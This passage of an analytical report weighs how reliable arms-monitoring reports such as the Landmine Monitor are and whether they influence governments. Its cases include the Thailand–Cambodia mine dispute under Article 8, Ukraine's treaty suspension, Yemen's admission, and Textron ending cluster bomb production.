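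The group also reports the accuracy of its own estimates, and not always consistently. In 2010 it said that its estimate had been 87 warheads off. In its 2024 account it recalls being off by 13 in 2011, when it says the official total was 5,112. The government's fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gives 5,113. The one-warhead difference is trivial, but it shows why someone outside the group should assess its accuracy.

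A good independent estimate can also catch official mistakes. Dr Cook, an American official, said in a recorded public appearance that the US nuclear stockpile had fallen 87% from its peak, which would have left 4,063 warheads. Kristensen and a colleague had estimated 4,650. Kristensen contacted Cook, who told him the percentage was an error, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*.

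In May 2010, Britain's foreign secretary said that the country's stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, which allows a looser test of the group's estimates. *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile* (Kristensen, 2010) acknowledged that the group's analysts had estimated 200. Since 225 was a ceiling, the true error may have been smaller than 25. Outsiders had also underestimated the British arsenal of the 1970s. After the new disclosure, *New Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen, 2011) put that arsenal at more than 500 warheads.

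None of this shows how accurate the estimates are for closed countries. In 2010 the same analysts estimated that Russia had about 12,000 warheads and China about 240, but neither government has released a total to compare. The method works well for the United States partly because its government publishes so much. Even the US record is getting old, since the last total the government released is for September 2023.

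### Casualties

The Monitor's yearly casualty totals change very little after publication. Its researchers first counted 7,073 casualties for 2020, as Air Force Times' *America and its foes remain in the way of a landmine-free future* reported. By 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines had raised the number to 7,093, an increase of 0.3%. The researchers could still have missed many victims, because an injury that nobody recorded won't turn up in a revision either.

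Casualty counts can change a lot before publication, depending heavily on the sources used. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), Myanmar's count for 2025 rose from 745 to 1,891 after the researchers added other sources to a preliminary figure that came entirely from the UN children's agency, UNICEF. The UNICEF figure was only about two-fifths of the Monitor's eventual count.

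In Nigeria, the government reported more antipersonnel mine casualties for 2025 than the Monitor did in its preliminary count, 577 compared with 296. The government's total matches a UN database in which air strikes and artillery fire caused a third of the incidents, so it seems to include casualties that mines didn't cause. But the Monitor's count also looks too low. If the air strikes and artillery fire caused about as many casualties per incident as the rest, removing them would still leave around 385. The Monitor's researchers used a single conflict database for Nigeria and called their figure a conservative minimum.

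Soldiers are probably the largest group missing from the data, because armies at war have little reason to publish such losses. The Monitor recorded 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, fewer than half as many as in Afghanistan, although two large armies were fighting across some of the most heavily mined land in the world. Worldwide, it recorded only 593 military casualties that year, a category that includes members of armed groups and some police.

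Because the totals depend on who is reporting, they can rise when researchers find more of the victims, even if no more people were hurt. For 2025, the researchers would have counted 5,783 casualties worldwide if they had used only UNICEF's figure for Myanmar, and would have reported a fall of 8% instead of a rise of about 10%.

The figures for particular weapons have a similar weakness. Recorded casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024. New mine-laying, above all in Myanmar, probably explains much of this increase. But the researchers could not determine the type of mine for another 761 casualties in 2024. If they have become better at identifying mines, some of the increase comes from casualties they would once have recorded as unspecified.

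Sometimes a rise in recorded casualties has an obvious cause. The researchers counted 277 civilian casualties in Ukraine in the first nine months of 2022, up from 58 in all of 2021, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Use of Landmines in Ukraine Poses Threat* (2022). The invasion brought more journalists and aid workers as well as more mines, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but better reporting alone could hardly explain the increase.

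### Contaminated land

Mine Action Review publishes its own country reports on mined areas, but they don't provide an independent check on the Landmine Monitor for the most secretive countries. Its *China Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) says that nobody knows the precise extent of mined land in China. It cites the Landmine Monitor's research for the statement that mines remain along most of the country's borders, so the agreement between the two publications on this point is not independent confirmation. Its *Russia Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) found no accurate estimate of the contamination in Russia, so there is no firm number to compare.

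Where governments do supply figures, their maps of suspected land often greatly overstate how much land has mines in it. In 2024 the mine treaty's members released 1,115 square kilometres of land that they had listed as dangerous. 80% of it needed no clearance, because survey teams had checked records, talked to residents and found no good reason to suspect mines. The original listings may still have been sensible precautions.

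Governments also miss minefields. Seven States Parties recorded more contaminated land in 2024 than in 2023 because surveyors had identified previously unknown areas. Mozambique declared in 2015 that it had cleared all its mines, but found more in 2016 and 2017 (Landmine Monitor, 2018). The Monitor's researchers repeat both kinds of error when they use a government's data.

The 2025 edition counted at least 57 contaminated states and other areas, and the 2026 edition counted at least 65. The later figure includes places where contamination is only suspected, which may explain some of the increase.

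### What the researchers missed

Some governments laid mines without the researchers noticing. Venezuela revealed in its transparency reports for 2002 and 2003 that it had laid antipersonnel mines in May 1998, five months after signing the treaty. Ecuador similarly admitted laying mines between 1995 and 1998. The treaty had not yet taken effect for either country. Both cases became public only because the treaty requires its members to file these reports.

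Nepal, which had not joined the treaty, told the researchers in the 1990s that it had no antipersonnel mines. They doubted this because a member of parliament had asked the government to remove mines stored in one area, so they listed Nepal as uncertain in 1999. Nepal's forces had been using mines against Maoist rebels since 1996, but the government did not admit this until 2002. The researchers added Nepal to their list of producers only in 2003, after army officers said state factories were making mines.

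Ukraine's listing as a cluster munition producer likewise came seven years after the missile test behind it.

The researchers acknowledge that their information is incomplete where access is worst, such as in the Sahel and on the front lines in Ukraine. A government's absence from the list of users is therefore much weaker evidence of non-use in a war zone or a closed country than in a country with a free press and working clearance teams.

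### Accusations that held up, and some that nobody can settle

There is no well-known case in which the researchers accused a government of using mines and later evidence cleared it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government would find it hard to prove that its soldiers did not lay a particular mine, so a false accusation could go uncorrected for decades.

Several findings have held up against official denials. Libyan officials used to say their country no longer had antipersonnel mines, but in 1999 the researchers listed it among the states with stockpiles. When government forces abandoned their depots during the 2011 war, outsiders found that Libya had acquired hundreds of thousands of antipersonnel and antivehicle mines. Iran said in 2002 that it had made no antipersonnel mines since 1988, but deminers in Afghanistan had already found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped as made in 1999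 and 2000.

In other cases the researchers began with a suspicion and strengthened it as evidence accumulated, as with the finding that North Korea had supplied Russia with cluster munitions. In 2023 they found evidence that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines around the city of Izium, as allAfrica's *Increase in Use of Land Mines Triggers Rise in Civilian Casualties* describes, and the 2026 edition reported new use by Ukrainian forces. Later findings by the same team are weaker confirmation than an opened depot or a government's admission, but they still add some support.

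The researchers have also refrained from accusing states when they lacked evidence. Russia denied using antipersonnel mines in its 2008 war with Georgia, and Human Rights Watch investigated and found no evidence that it had. The campaign could easily have repeated the charge, since Russia had been laying mines in Chechnya for years.

It is less clear whether Georgia itself used mines. The 2004 edition reported that Georgian forces appeared to have used them every year since 2001. The government repeatedly denied this, and the researchers called the evidence for the latest year "compelling" but did not list that use as confirmed.

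The list of mine producers has changed more often, usually because a government said something new. The researchers removed Egypt and Iraq in 2005 after receiving statements from both. Egypt had told them unofficially that it stopped production in 1988, so it may have been wrongly listed for years. Iraq was correctly listed, since one of its diplomats acknowledged that production had continued until shortly before the 2003 invasion. Nepal was making mines during the same period but was not listed.

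### Where the method is reliable

The monitors are most reliable when they report that a weapon exists or has been used, and when other people can examine the physical evidence. A production stamp or an abandoned depot can be evidence against a government's account. The monitors' findings about who used a weapon are reliable when several kinds of evidence point to the same army, but much less reliable for a single explosion in a place where both sides have the same mines.

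Reported quantities are reliable when researchers can start from a recent official figure, as they can with American warheads, or when many people have recorded the same events. Casualty totals are best read as minimums. A change in those totals is best treated as a real trend only if the sources have stayed much the same or other evidence supports it. An estimate of what a secretive government keeps in storage may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and such an error can last for 15 years, as it did in the Chinese case.

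A proper audit would not be hard to start. In 2004 the researchers divided the governments they had accused since 1999 of using mines into 16 with confirmed use and five with compelling evidence of it. Someone could check how many of those 21 cases have since gained or lost support. Recent editions are harder to score this way because they no longer use such clear categories.

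## What happens when a member state is accused of breaking a ban?

When researchers find evidence against a State Party to the Mine Ban Treaty, the other members can demand an explanation under Article 8 and, by majority vote, send investigators, but they have nearly always preferred quiet talks.

The talks come under the article's first paragraph, which commits members to cooperate over compliance. Most are handled by the Committee on Cooperative Compliance, which is made up of five member states. It considers "objectively and informally" whether an accusation is potentially credible and what follow-up might be appropriate, according to its *Preliminary Observations* (2025). It exists to help members comply in a "supportive and amicable manner". The first formal step, set out in the article's second paragraph, is a request for clarification sent through the UN Secretary-General.

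### Thailand and Cambodia

On 16 July 2025 a mine exploded under three Thai soldiers patrolling near the Cambodian border. Thailand said that the soldiers were on an established route inside its territory, that the mine was of a type its army neither uses nor stocks, and that someone had laid it recently. After a second explosion a week later, the two armies fought for four days, until a ceasefire on 28 July. Explosions continued after the ceasefire, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists the incidents Thailand reported up to September.

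| Date in 2025 | Place | What Thailand reported |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Chong Bok, Ubon Ratchathani province | Three soldiers set off a mine |
| 23 July | Chong An Ma crossing, Ubon Ratchathani | One soldier lost a leg; four others hurt |
| 4 August | A position Cambodian troops had held during the fighting | 18 mines found, two in the ground and 16 in a sack |
| 9 August | Chong Don Ao–Krissana, Si Sa Ket province | One soldier lost a foot; two others hurt |
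| 12 August | Near Ta Muen Thom temple, Surin province | One soldier lost a leg |
| 27 August | West of Ta Kwai temple, Surin | Three soldiers hurt |
| 20 September | Near Phu Makua hill, Si Sa Ket | Four PMN-2 mines found on a patrol route |

A British-based mine expert who had worked in Cambodia examined images taken by the Thai military and Reuters of the PMN-2 mines, and concluded that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia argued that erosion, floods and shifting vegetation can make old mines look newer than they are. The expert replied that the mines showed no other signs of ageing, and that floodwater could hardly clean mines and then "bury them tidily again".

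This is good evidence of when someone laid the mines, but it doesn't show who did. The sack of mines is more incriminating, because Thai troops say they found it among munitions abandoned at a position that Cambodian soldiers had occupied. But that evidence depends on the word of the Thai army, which was a party to the fighting.

Cambodia replied that the mines were old, that they were in Cambodia and not Thailand, and that nobody had carried out a credible independent investigation. The location matters for the border dispute, but it is no defence under the treaty, which also forbids members to lay antipersonnel mines on their own land. The age of the mines matters much more. Decades of war left the border heavily mined, as Cambodia's mine-action authority pointed out in February 2026 when it again denied laying new mines (AKP, *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports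 of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border*, 2026).

#### The request for clarification

Thailand sent its request to the Secretary-General on 24 July 2025, the day after the second explosion. He asked for more information, which Thailand supplied on 22 August, and Cambodia replied in October. The treaty gives a government 28 days to answer. Cambodia's reply came at least 40 days after Thailand's fuller submission, though it may have met the deadline if the UN was slow to pass the request on.

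Thailand also looked for support elsewhere. It presented its evidence to 40 diplomats from member states in Geneva on 15 August, and three days later gave the International Campaign to Ban Landmines a copy of its submission to the compliance committee. The campaign could not rule on the dispute, but its researchers would describe it in that year's *Landmine Monitor*.

The Committee on Cooperative Compliance met the two countries' ambassadors separately, according to its *Activities and Priorities for Implementation 2025-2026* (2025). Cambodia was one of the committee's five members, along with Belgium, Germany, Japan and Peru. The committee's account doesn't mention whether Cambodia stood aside while the other members discussed the accusation. Even if it did, Thailand had some reason to want a channel outside the committee.

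Nobody appears to have made a formal request for clarification under Article 8 for more than 26 years after the treaty took effect in March 1999. The Delegation of Thailand (2025) told the other members on 4 December, "Article 8 is never been used before," but the committee had been working under the article's first paragraph for years.

#### The proposed fact-finding mission

Thailand found Cambodia's reply unsatisfactory. On 1 December 2025, as the States Parties opened their yearly meeting in Geneva, it asked for further clarification and raised two new incidents. On the last day, its foreign minister said that seven Thai soldiers had now lost legs (Phuangketkeow, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Sihasak Phuangketkeow, Minister of Foreign Affairs of Thailand*). He cited a video of Cambodian personnel training to lay PMN-2 mines and said observers from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc,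 had confirmed that the mines were freshly laid. He asked the Secretary-General to use his good offices to help set up an independent fact-finding mission.

The members took no position on who was right. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that they "took note" of the committee's work, a UN briefing on the Secretary-General's activities, and the views of both governments. The passage on the dispute contains no finding and does not mention a mission. AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025) reports that the same meeting gave Cambodia until the end of 2030 to clear its old minefields. Granting the extension was sensible, because refusing it would not have helped settle the accusation, but it also shows how little the dispute affected Cambodia's standing.

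Thailand's minister asked the UN to help arrange a mission, although Article 8 lets the members send one by majority vote. Thailand may have doubted that it could win the vote. It may also have wanted Cambodia's consent, because a mission that Cambodia obstructed would see little except the evidence Thailand already held.

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) urged Thailand and Cambodia to investigate together, with neutral outsiders if necessary. That November, the *Landmine Monitor* reported evidence of new mine use on the border but did not name a culprit. According to the Cambodian news site CEN (2026), Cambodia argued in its defence at the next yearly meeting, on 3 December 2026, that the reports Thailand relied on, including the *Landmine Monitor*, did not identify who had laid the mines.

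Cambodia also objected that Thailand was acting as accuser, investigator and judge. Thai forces controlled the sites and the evidence, and had chosen what the outside observers could examine. The objection is reasonable, at least when the ASEAN finding is used as evidence of who laid the mines. Cambodia added that evidence could lose its value after one side had held it for a year or so.

Cambodia said it would cooperate with any fact-finding mission under Article 8. Both governments had now publicly accepted the idea of a mission, but more than 16 months after Thailand's request, there was still no sign that anyone had sent one. Either government could test whether the other would stand by its position by asking the members to vote on a mission.

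### Ukraine

Russian forces held the Ukrainian city of Izium for much of 2022. After Ukraine retook it that September, Human Rights Watch investigators spent about three weeks in the district and interviewed more than 100 people. They concluded that rockets had scattered PFM mines over nine areas, and verified 11 civilian casualties. Both armies have this mine, so the evidence against Ukraine was mainly where the mines landed. Nearly all the areas were close to Russian positions, and Russian troops had little reason to scatter mines around themselves.

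In 2023 Ukraine publicly promised to investigate possible mine use by its soldiers. It told the other members in June 2024 that it was doing so and was complying with its obligations, and made a similar statement a year later. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch told the members that there had still been no update.

The compliance committee dealt with Ukraine by its usual method, friendly discussion. The Phnom Penh Post's *Thuch highlights Ukraine at Committee on Cooperative Compliance meeting* describes one such discussion, held before the November 2024 review conference. During that discussion, a Ukrainian representative praised the treaty and asked for help with mine clearance. That November, the United States announced that it was sending Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and the Ukrainian government appeared to welcome them. News reports showed Ukrainian soldiers handling the mines in early 2025.

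Members of the committee met Ukrainian diplomats three more times between February and June 2025 to discuss the alleged use and the American transfers. On the day of the third meeting, they also met Human Rights Watch and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The NGOs therefore had direct access to the governments responsible for following up their findings, but this did not produce a public answer from Ukraine.

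The researchers also found posts by Ukrainian units suggesting that their forces had used antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently dropped by drones. They could not tell how many. Soldiers' own posts are weaker evidence than a field investigation but harder to dismiss than an enemy's accusation.

#### The suspension

On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the mine ban treaty until the end of the war. In an explanatory note to the Ukrainian bill, Ukraine argued that it had signed the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised not to use force against it. Russia's invasion was therefore, according to the note, a "fundamental change of circumstances". Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to suspend a treaty for that reason.

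The International Campaign to Ban Landmines drew on an analysis by Human Rights Watch to reject the argument. It makes three main points:

- The treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war.
- Ukraine knew when it joined that the treaty applied in every war, whoever started it. A war is therefore one of the circumstances the treaty was written for.
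- Article 73 of the Vienna Convention prevents a state from relying on a change of circumstances during armed conflict.

The last point is the weakest. Article 73 provides only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities, which gives Ukraine little support but doesn't defeat its argument. The first point is much stronger, because a state that could suspend the treaty in wartime would not need the withdrawal clause that the drafters restricted so carefully.

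Ukraine announced its suspension of the treaty three years after the rockets fell around Izium, so the suspension, even if valid, has no bearing on whether Ukrainian forces broke the treaty in 2022.

The other members discussed the suspension at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that "after challenging negotiations" they concluded that the treaty does not permit a state to suspend its obligations. They also invited Ukraine to continue a cooperative dialogue with the treaty's officials, according to Anadolu's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*. The members took a firm legal position on the suspension, where the facts were public and undisputed, but no government had formally requested clarification about the mine use itself.

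By June 2026 Ukraine had also failed to file its yearly transparency report, so the members had no new figures on its remaining stockpile. Human Rights Watch asked the committee and other governments to request an immediate investigation and to hold Ukraine to the same standards as any other member.

Most members had strong reasons to be lenient with Ukraine. It was defending itself against an invasion by a state that had never joined the treaty and was laying far more mines. Governments had some financial leverage, since international donors gave $252.4 million for mine action in Ukraine in 2024, a third of their mine-action funding that year. But cutting that money would mainly have hurt people who live among the mines.

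### Yemen

The Yemeni government eventually admitted a violation of the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid antipersonnel mines at Bani Jarmooz, near Sanaa. Yemen had been a State Party since the treaty took effect and had declared in 2002 that it had destroyed its stockpile. Either the declaration was wrong or the troops had obtained the mines later.

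The mines were injuring local people by the end of 2011, but the case attracted little international attention until 2013. Human Rights Watch researchers visited the area that April and published their findings in May. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took up the case with the Yemeni government and with other members. In November 2013 the prime minister's office acknowledged a violation. At the members' meeting the next month, Yemen promised to investigate, identify those responsible and report back during 2014.

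In March 2014 Yemen's government reported that military prosecutors had begun an investigation. Houthi rebels seized Sanaa that September, and a much larger war followed. There is no public record of anyone being convicted for laying the mines. Yemen was still updating the other members on mine-use investigations in December 2025, when ICBL's *Statement on Compliance* (2025) thanked it and Sudan for doing so. By then Yemen also had other allegations to investigate, because the later war had brought much more mine-laying.

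The NGOs and the other members obtained an admission without requesting clarification or threatening to. But the admission was unusually easy to make. Saleh had left office in February 2012, and his son Ahmed, who commanded the Republican Guard during the uprising, had lost his post. Yemen's new government was admitting to something its predecessors' forces had done. In Ukraine, the same president has been in office throughout, and an admission would concern an army that is still fighting. Cambodia would have to admit that it had planted mines against a neighbour during a territorial dispute.

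### What only governments could add

Human Rights Watch found the evidence in Yemen and around Izium, and both cases might otherwise have attracted little notice outside the affected communities. Thailand discovered the mines without an NGO's help, because its own soldiers were stepping on them, but it lacked an independent witness. The *Landmine Monitor* published a finding that someone had used new mines, which was part of what Thailand wanted, but it did not support the accusation against Cambodia.

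The *Landmine Monitor* researchers did not accept Thailand's case on Thai evidence. This frustrated Thailand, but it is probably also why the report is worth citing. If they had accepted it, Cambodia could have dismissed them as partisans. Instead, Cambodia quoted their caution, and so relied on a report that also contains the finding of new mine use.

Militaries hold most of the missing evidence in both ongoing cases. For Izium, it would include orders to rocket units, ammunition records and the testimony of the crews. For the Thai border, it would include Cambodian patrol logs and a count of any PMN-2s still in army stores. An NGO sees such material only if a government opens its files or someone leaks them. A mission under Article 8 could ask for it on site, though the government might hide the records.

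Governments can also settle a legal question in a way that campaigners can't. Human Rights Watch published its case against Ukraine's suspension in September 2025. Three months later the States Parties reached the same conclusion, which put Ukraine in dispute with the treaty's members as well as an advocacy group. As far as anyone can tell, the decision did not bring Ukraine back to the meetings or stop its forces from using mines. But the next government at war will find it harder to argue that the treaty's members accept suspension.

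None of the three governments has faced a penalty. The member states cannot collectively impose one, and individual governments have been reluctant to use their funding and weapons transfers as leverage.

### Do the reports make it easier to avoid Article 8?

Members may have neglected Article 8 partly because NGOs were doing the unpleasant work of accusing other members. A government worried about Izium could cite Human Rights Watch's findings and express concern at a meeting without making the accusation itself. By December 2025, more than two years after Ukraine promised an investigation, no member had sent it a formal question. The only government that has made a request under Article 8 did so when its own soldiers were losing their legs.

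Governments avoid formal accusations even under treaties that have no yearly campaign report like the *Landmine Monitor*. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member used its right to ask for a short-notice inspection. A government that makes an accusation risks retaliation, has to reveal some of what it knows, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. These reasons would apply to the mine treaty even without the *Monitor*. Its reports may make governments more comfortable doing nothing, but they probably don't cause the inaction, and they also make it more embarrassing by putting the unanswered accusation in print.

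Defenders of the cooperative approach can cite Yemen and the fact that governments keep talking to the committee. Thailand praised the committee's efforts on 4 December 2025, the day before it asked for a fact-finding mission. Its delegation said it remained committed to settling the matter through its existing channels with Cambodia. Human Rights Watch also prefers cooperation. It asked Thailand and Cambodia to investigate in the spirit of the first paragraph of Article 8, and has not publicly pressed for a formal request to Ukraine. A government that is openly accused may stop attending, and the members would then lose the information it was providing.

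That last argument is weak in Ukraine's case, because Ukraine stopped attending anyway. Three years of friendly discussion had produced a promise and some statements that an investigation was under way. Thailand's request at least got a written reply within a few months and put the dispute on the agenda of the yearly meeting. Neither the request nor the committee's talks have established who laid the mines.

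Cooperation seems to work best when a government has its own reasons to tell the truth, as Yemen's had in 2013. When it doesn't, someone has to set a deadline. Members can use both methods at once, as they did with Thailand and Cambodia, but they have no rule for moving from one to the other. They could agree, for example, that if a government has not answered a credible public finding within a year, the committee's other members will jointly request clarification. The request would only be a question, and no single country would have to act as the accuser.

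A rule of this kind would also protect the evidence. Investigators can usually tell a mine laid last month from one laid decades ago, but this gets harder with each rainy season. Soldiers leave the army, and the longer one side holds the recovered mines, the more open it is to accusations of tampering from the other.

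## Do the reports change what governments and companies do?

The reports sometimes change behaviour, but the clearest examples are small. After questions from the Landmine Monitor's researchers, governments have corrected declarations, cut the number of mines they keep for training and put informal promises in writing. It is much harder to find a government that gave up a weapon it wanted because of a yearly report.

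### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The influence of *Landmine Monitor* is hard to separate from that of the Mine Ban Treaty and the campaign, because all three push governments in the same direction, often through the same people. The first report came out two months after the treaty took effect, so there is almost no period when the treaty was in force without it. The reports also covered every country from the start, which leaves no unmonitored governments for comparison.

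Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Monitor's global research from 1999 to 2005, assessed its impact in *What if No one's Watching* (2006) and in a chapter of UNIDIR's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action*, written at about the same time. In the chapter, she concedes that the effectiveness of such work is "sometimes difficult to demonstrate empirically", because other people use the findings without crediting them and governments change policies without admitting why. She attributes the worldwide fall in mine use since the early 1990s to the broader stigma against the weapon and the end of several wars, not to the campaign alone. But she also writes that the knowledge of being tracked has "undoubtedly influenced" governments outside the treaty, though she offers little direct evidence.

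### How a report could have an effect

A yearly report could influence conduct in several ways:

- Diplomats can use it as a reference work when they prepare for meetings or question another government.
- The prospect of bad publicity can push officials to change a policy before the next edition.
- Investors and courts can use its lists of producers to decide which companies a ban covers.
- Donors can use its figures on casualties and contaminated land to decide where to send money.

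Diplomats use the *Landmine Monitor*. According to the UNIDIR chapter, governments often copied wording from its country profiles into their own transparency reports. A Canadian-led group that recruited new members for the treaty used the *Monitor* as its baseline. This shows that officials found the report useful, but not that they would have acted differently without it.

The evidence that the reports influence donors is weaker. Funding in 2024 was not proportional to the casualties the Monitor recorded. Ukraine received a third of international mine-action funding but had fewer than 5% of the world's recorded casualties, while Myanmar had almost a third of the casualties. Donors had other reasons to favour Ukraine, including the size of its minefields and a government willing to work with clearance teams.

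Courts could use a list of producers to decide whether a bank had broken a national law against investing in cluster munitions, but no well-known judgment has depended on such a list.

### What the insiders' cases show

*Norms, persuasion and practice* (Kjellman, 2003) reviews the first four editions of the *Landmine Monitor* and their role as a civil-society tool for monitoring the treaty. A review of a single programme can explain how influence might work, but it can't test cause and effect without a comparison. Wareham's accounts have the same limitation, and she was also assessing her own work. Her individual cases are still useful where the sequence of events is on record.

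She calls Ecuador a "clear example" of the Monitor influencing a state. Ecuador had declared it would keep 170,344 mines for training, far more than any army needs for that purpose. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines raised the matter at a meeting in May 2000, and other governments then asked Ecuador about it. A member of Ecuador's delegation told the campaign the number was a mistake. That August, Ecuador declared it would keep only 16,000.

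However, Ecuador also reported that it had sent the other 154,344 mines for destruction between March and July 2000. If so, it started before the May meeting, and the campaign may only have caught a clerical error. The later cut from 16,000 mines to 3,970 is better evidence of influence, since the campaign was pressing all members to keep fewer. By about 2005, 22 governments had reduced the number of mines they planned to keep.

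Nigeria's army said in 2001 that it had no mines left. After a fire at an ammunition depot in Lagos in January 2002, Nigerian officials showed other States Parties photographs of the wreckage. The researchers spotted antipersonnel mines in the photographs and asked Nigeria to explain. In 2004 Nigeria declared 3,364 mines and said it would keep them all for training. The researchers' questions probably helped produce an honest declaration, but they did not lead Nigeria to give up any mines.

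The Monitor has also had some success with governments outside the treaty. Wareham credits its repeated requests with persuading Egypt, Finland, Israel and Poland to formally renounce mine production. Egypt made its informal claim official at a treaty conference in Nairobi in 2004. Neither Egypt nor Israel was on the Monitor's list of producers in 2025, so their commitments appear to have lasted.

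Governments that had accepted the weaker UN rules on mines used to keep their yearly reports under those rules confidential. The Monitor's researchers kept obtaining the reports and publishing their contents, and the governments eventually released the reports themselves. By then secrecy served little purpose, so the researchers plausibly contributed to the change.

Other improvements are hard to attribute to the Monitor because they have several possible causes. The share of members that had filed their first transparency report rose from 63% in 2001 to 96% in October 2005. The Monitor's researchers had been reminding ministries of their deadlines, but Belgium also led a group of governments working on the problem, and a research organisation had published a guide to filling in the forms.

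Publicity did not stop Angola from using mines. Angolan officials admitted that their forces kept using them after the country signed the treaty in 1997. The campaign condemned this in the press and at treaty meetings, but the use continued until around the time of the April 2002 peace agreement. Wareham herself cites Angola as evidence of the limits of naming and shaming.

The Monitor's data would allow a better test. In 2005 the campaign singled out Brazil, Türkiye, Algeria, Bangladesh and Sweden, which together held nearly a third of the mines members kept for training. A researcher could check whether these five cut their holdings faster than governments with slightly fewer mines, whom the campaign did not single out.

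### Do published ratings move governments?

There is better evidence from research on human trafficking. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's yearly report on trafficking, which grades governments on their efforts to stop it. The grades run from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), with a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. The first report, in 2001, covered only 79 countries, so Kelley and Simmons had a comparison group of governments that the United States was not yet grading. The weapons monitors have no such group.

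They examined how soon each country made all forms of human trafficking a crime, using data from 2000 to 2011. Their statistical model estimated the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given year, allowing for other influences such as civil liberties, the share of women in parliament and what neighbouring countries had done. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass the law as countries outside it.

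| Grade in the US report | Likelihood of passing the law in a given year, compared with ungraded countries |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times as high |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times as high (statistically weak) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times as high |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times as high |

After a government first fell to the watch list or below, its chance of passing the law also rose, roughly doubling by the third year.

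Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the United States had criticised governments that were about to act anyway. Countries entered the report mainly because they had a larger trafficking problem and more information was available about it. Governments with bad grades tended to be more repressive and corrupt, and repressive governments were generally slower to pass the law. But the good results for Tier 1 could mean either that scrutiny helps even well-behaved governments or that many of them were already working on legislation. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that their statistics cannot settle causality, though their test is still much more serious than any that has been made of the weapons monitors.

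Some officials also openly care about their country's rating. Pakistan's interior ministry called the country's place on the watch list a "cause of concern" and took credit when the United States raised the rating.

The evidence from American trafficking grades may apply only partly to reports by campaigners. The United States can withhold aid over a bad grade, although it has rarely done so, and scrutiny was also linked to new laws in countries that received no American aid. Kelley and Simmons argue that a rating draws on the standing of its issuer, but they leave open whether private raters can have the same effect. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019), they were still asking which actors can use ratings effectively, and on which issues. Governments can also pass a criminal law more easily than they can give up a weapon their generals want.

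The *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* comes closest to such a grading system. Two countries' grades improved for 2025, Armenia's and Kazakhstan's, but neither improvement appears to be a response to the Monitor. There is no public evidence that Kazakhstan asked Russia to stay away from its test range, though it may have done so privately.

### Textron and the last American cluster bomb

Textron, a Rhode Island conglomerate, was the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions. It made the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions carry 40 warheads that use sensors to find vehicles. The United States never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so Textron was free to keep making the weapon.

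| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | Norwegian ethics advisers clear the weapon for investors |
| January 2009 | Norway's oil fund excludes Textron |
| 2015 to early 2016 | Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International document its use in Yemen |
| 27 May 2016 | The United States suspends transfers to Saudi Arabia |
| 30 August 2016 | Textron's board decides to end production |
| 1 September 2016 | The *Cluster Munition Monitor 2016* comes out |
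| By July 2017 | Textron completes its last delivery |

#### From Yemen to the suspended sale

In a notice to Congress about the Saudi sale, the U.S. Department of Defense promised that no more than 1% of the explosives would fail to go off. It also required Saudi Arabia to use the weapon only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians were known to be present or normally lived.

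Investigators could check both conditions on the ground. Human Rights Watch found that the Saudi-led coalition had repeatedly used cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen, and that several CBU-105s had not worked as reliably as the rules required. In early May 2016, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) called on the United States to investigate whether this use violated American law. The suspension came three weeks later. A US official attributed it to reports that cluster munitions had been used where civilians were allegedly present, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*. Human Rights Watch thought the government was probably worried about its own export rules as well as civilian suffering.

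Field evidence very likely contributed to the suspension, because the government's explanation matches what the investigators had published. The government also had other reasons to act, since the Saudi campaign was becoming controversial in Washington.

#### From the suspended sale to the end of production

Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing to American financial regulators, gives "reduced orders" as the reason for ending production of its cluster bombs. It says that sales had relied on foreign customers and required approval from both the executive branch and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made difficult to get. The company did not accept the humanitarian case against the bomb, which its spokesman called "smart" and "reliable" in AFP's *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016).

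Weak demand is the main rival explanation for Textron's decision to end production. The United States had not budgeted new money to buy the weapon for itself since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, so production depended on exports. It might have ended within a few years even without the evidence from Yemen. But the two explanations are compatible. A large American order could have let Textron wait for the controversy to pass. Without one, the company had little other demand to rely on when export approvals became difficult. The suspension probably brought forward a closure that falling orders had already made likely.

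#### How much did investors matter?

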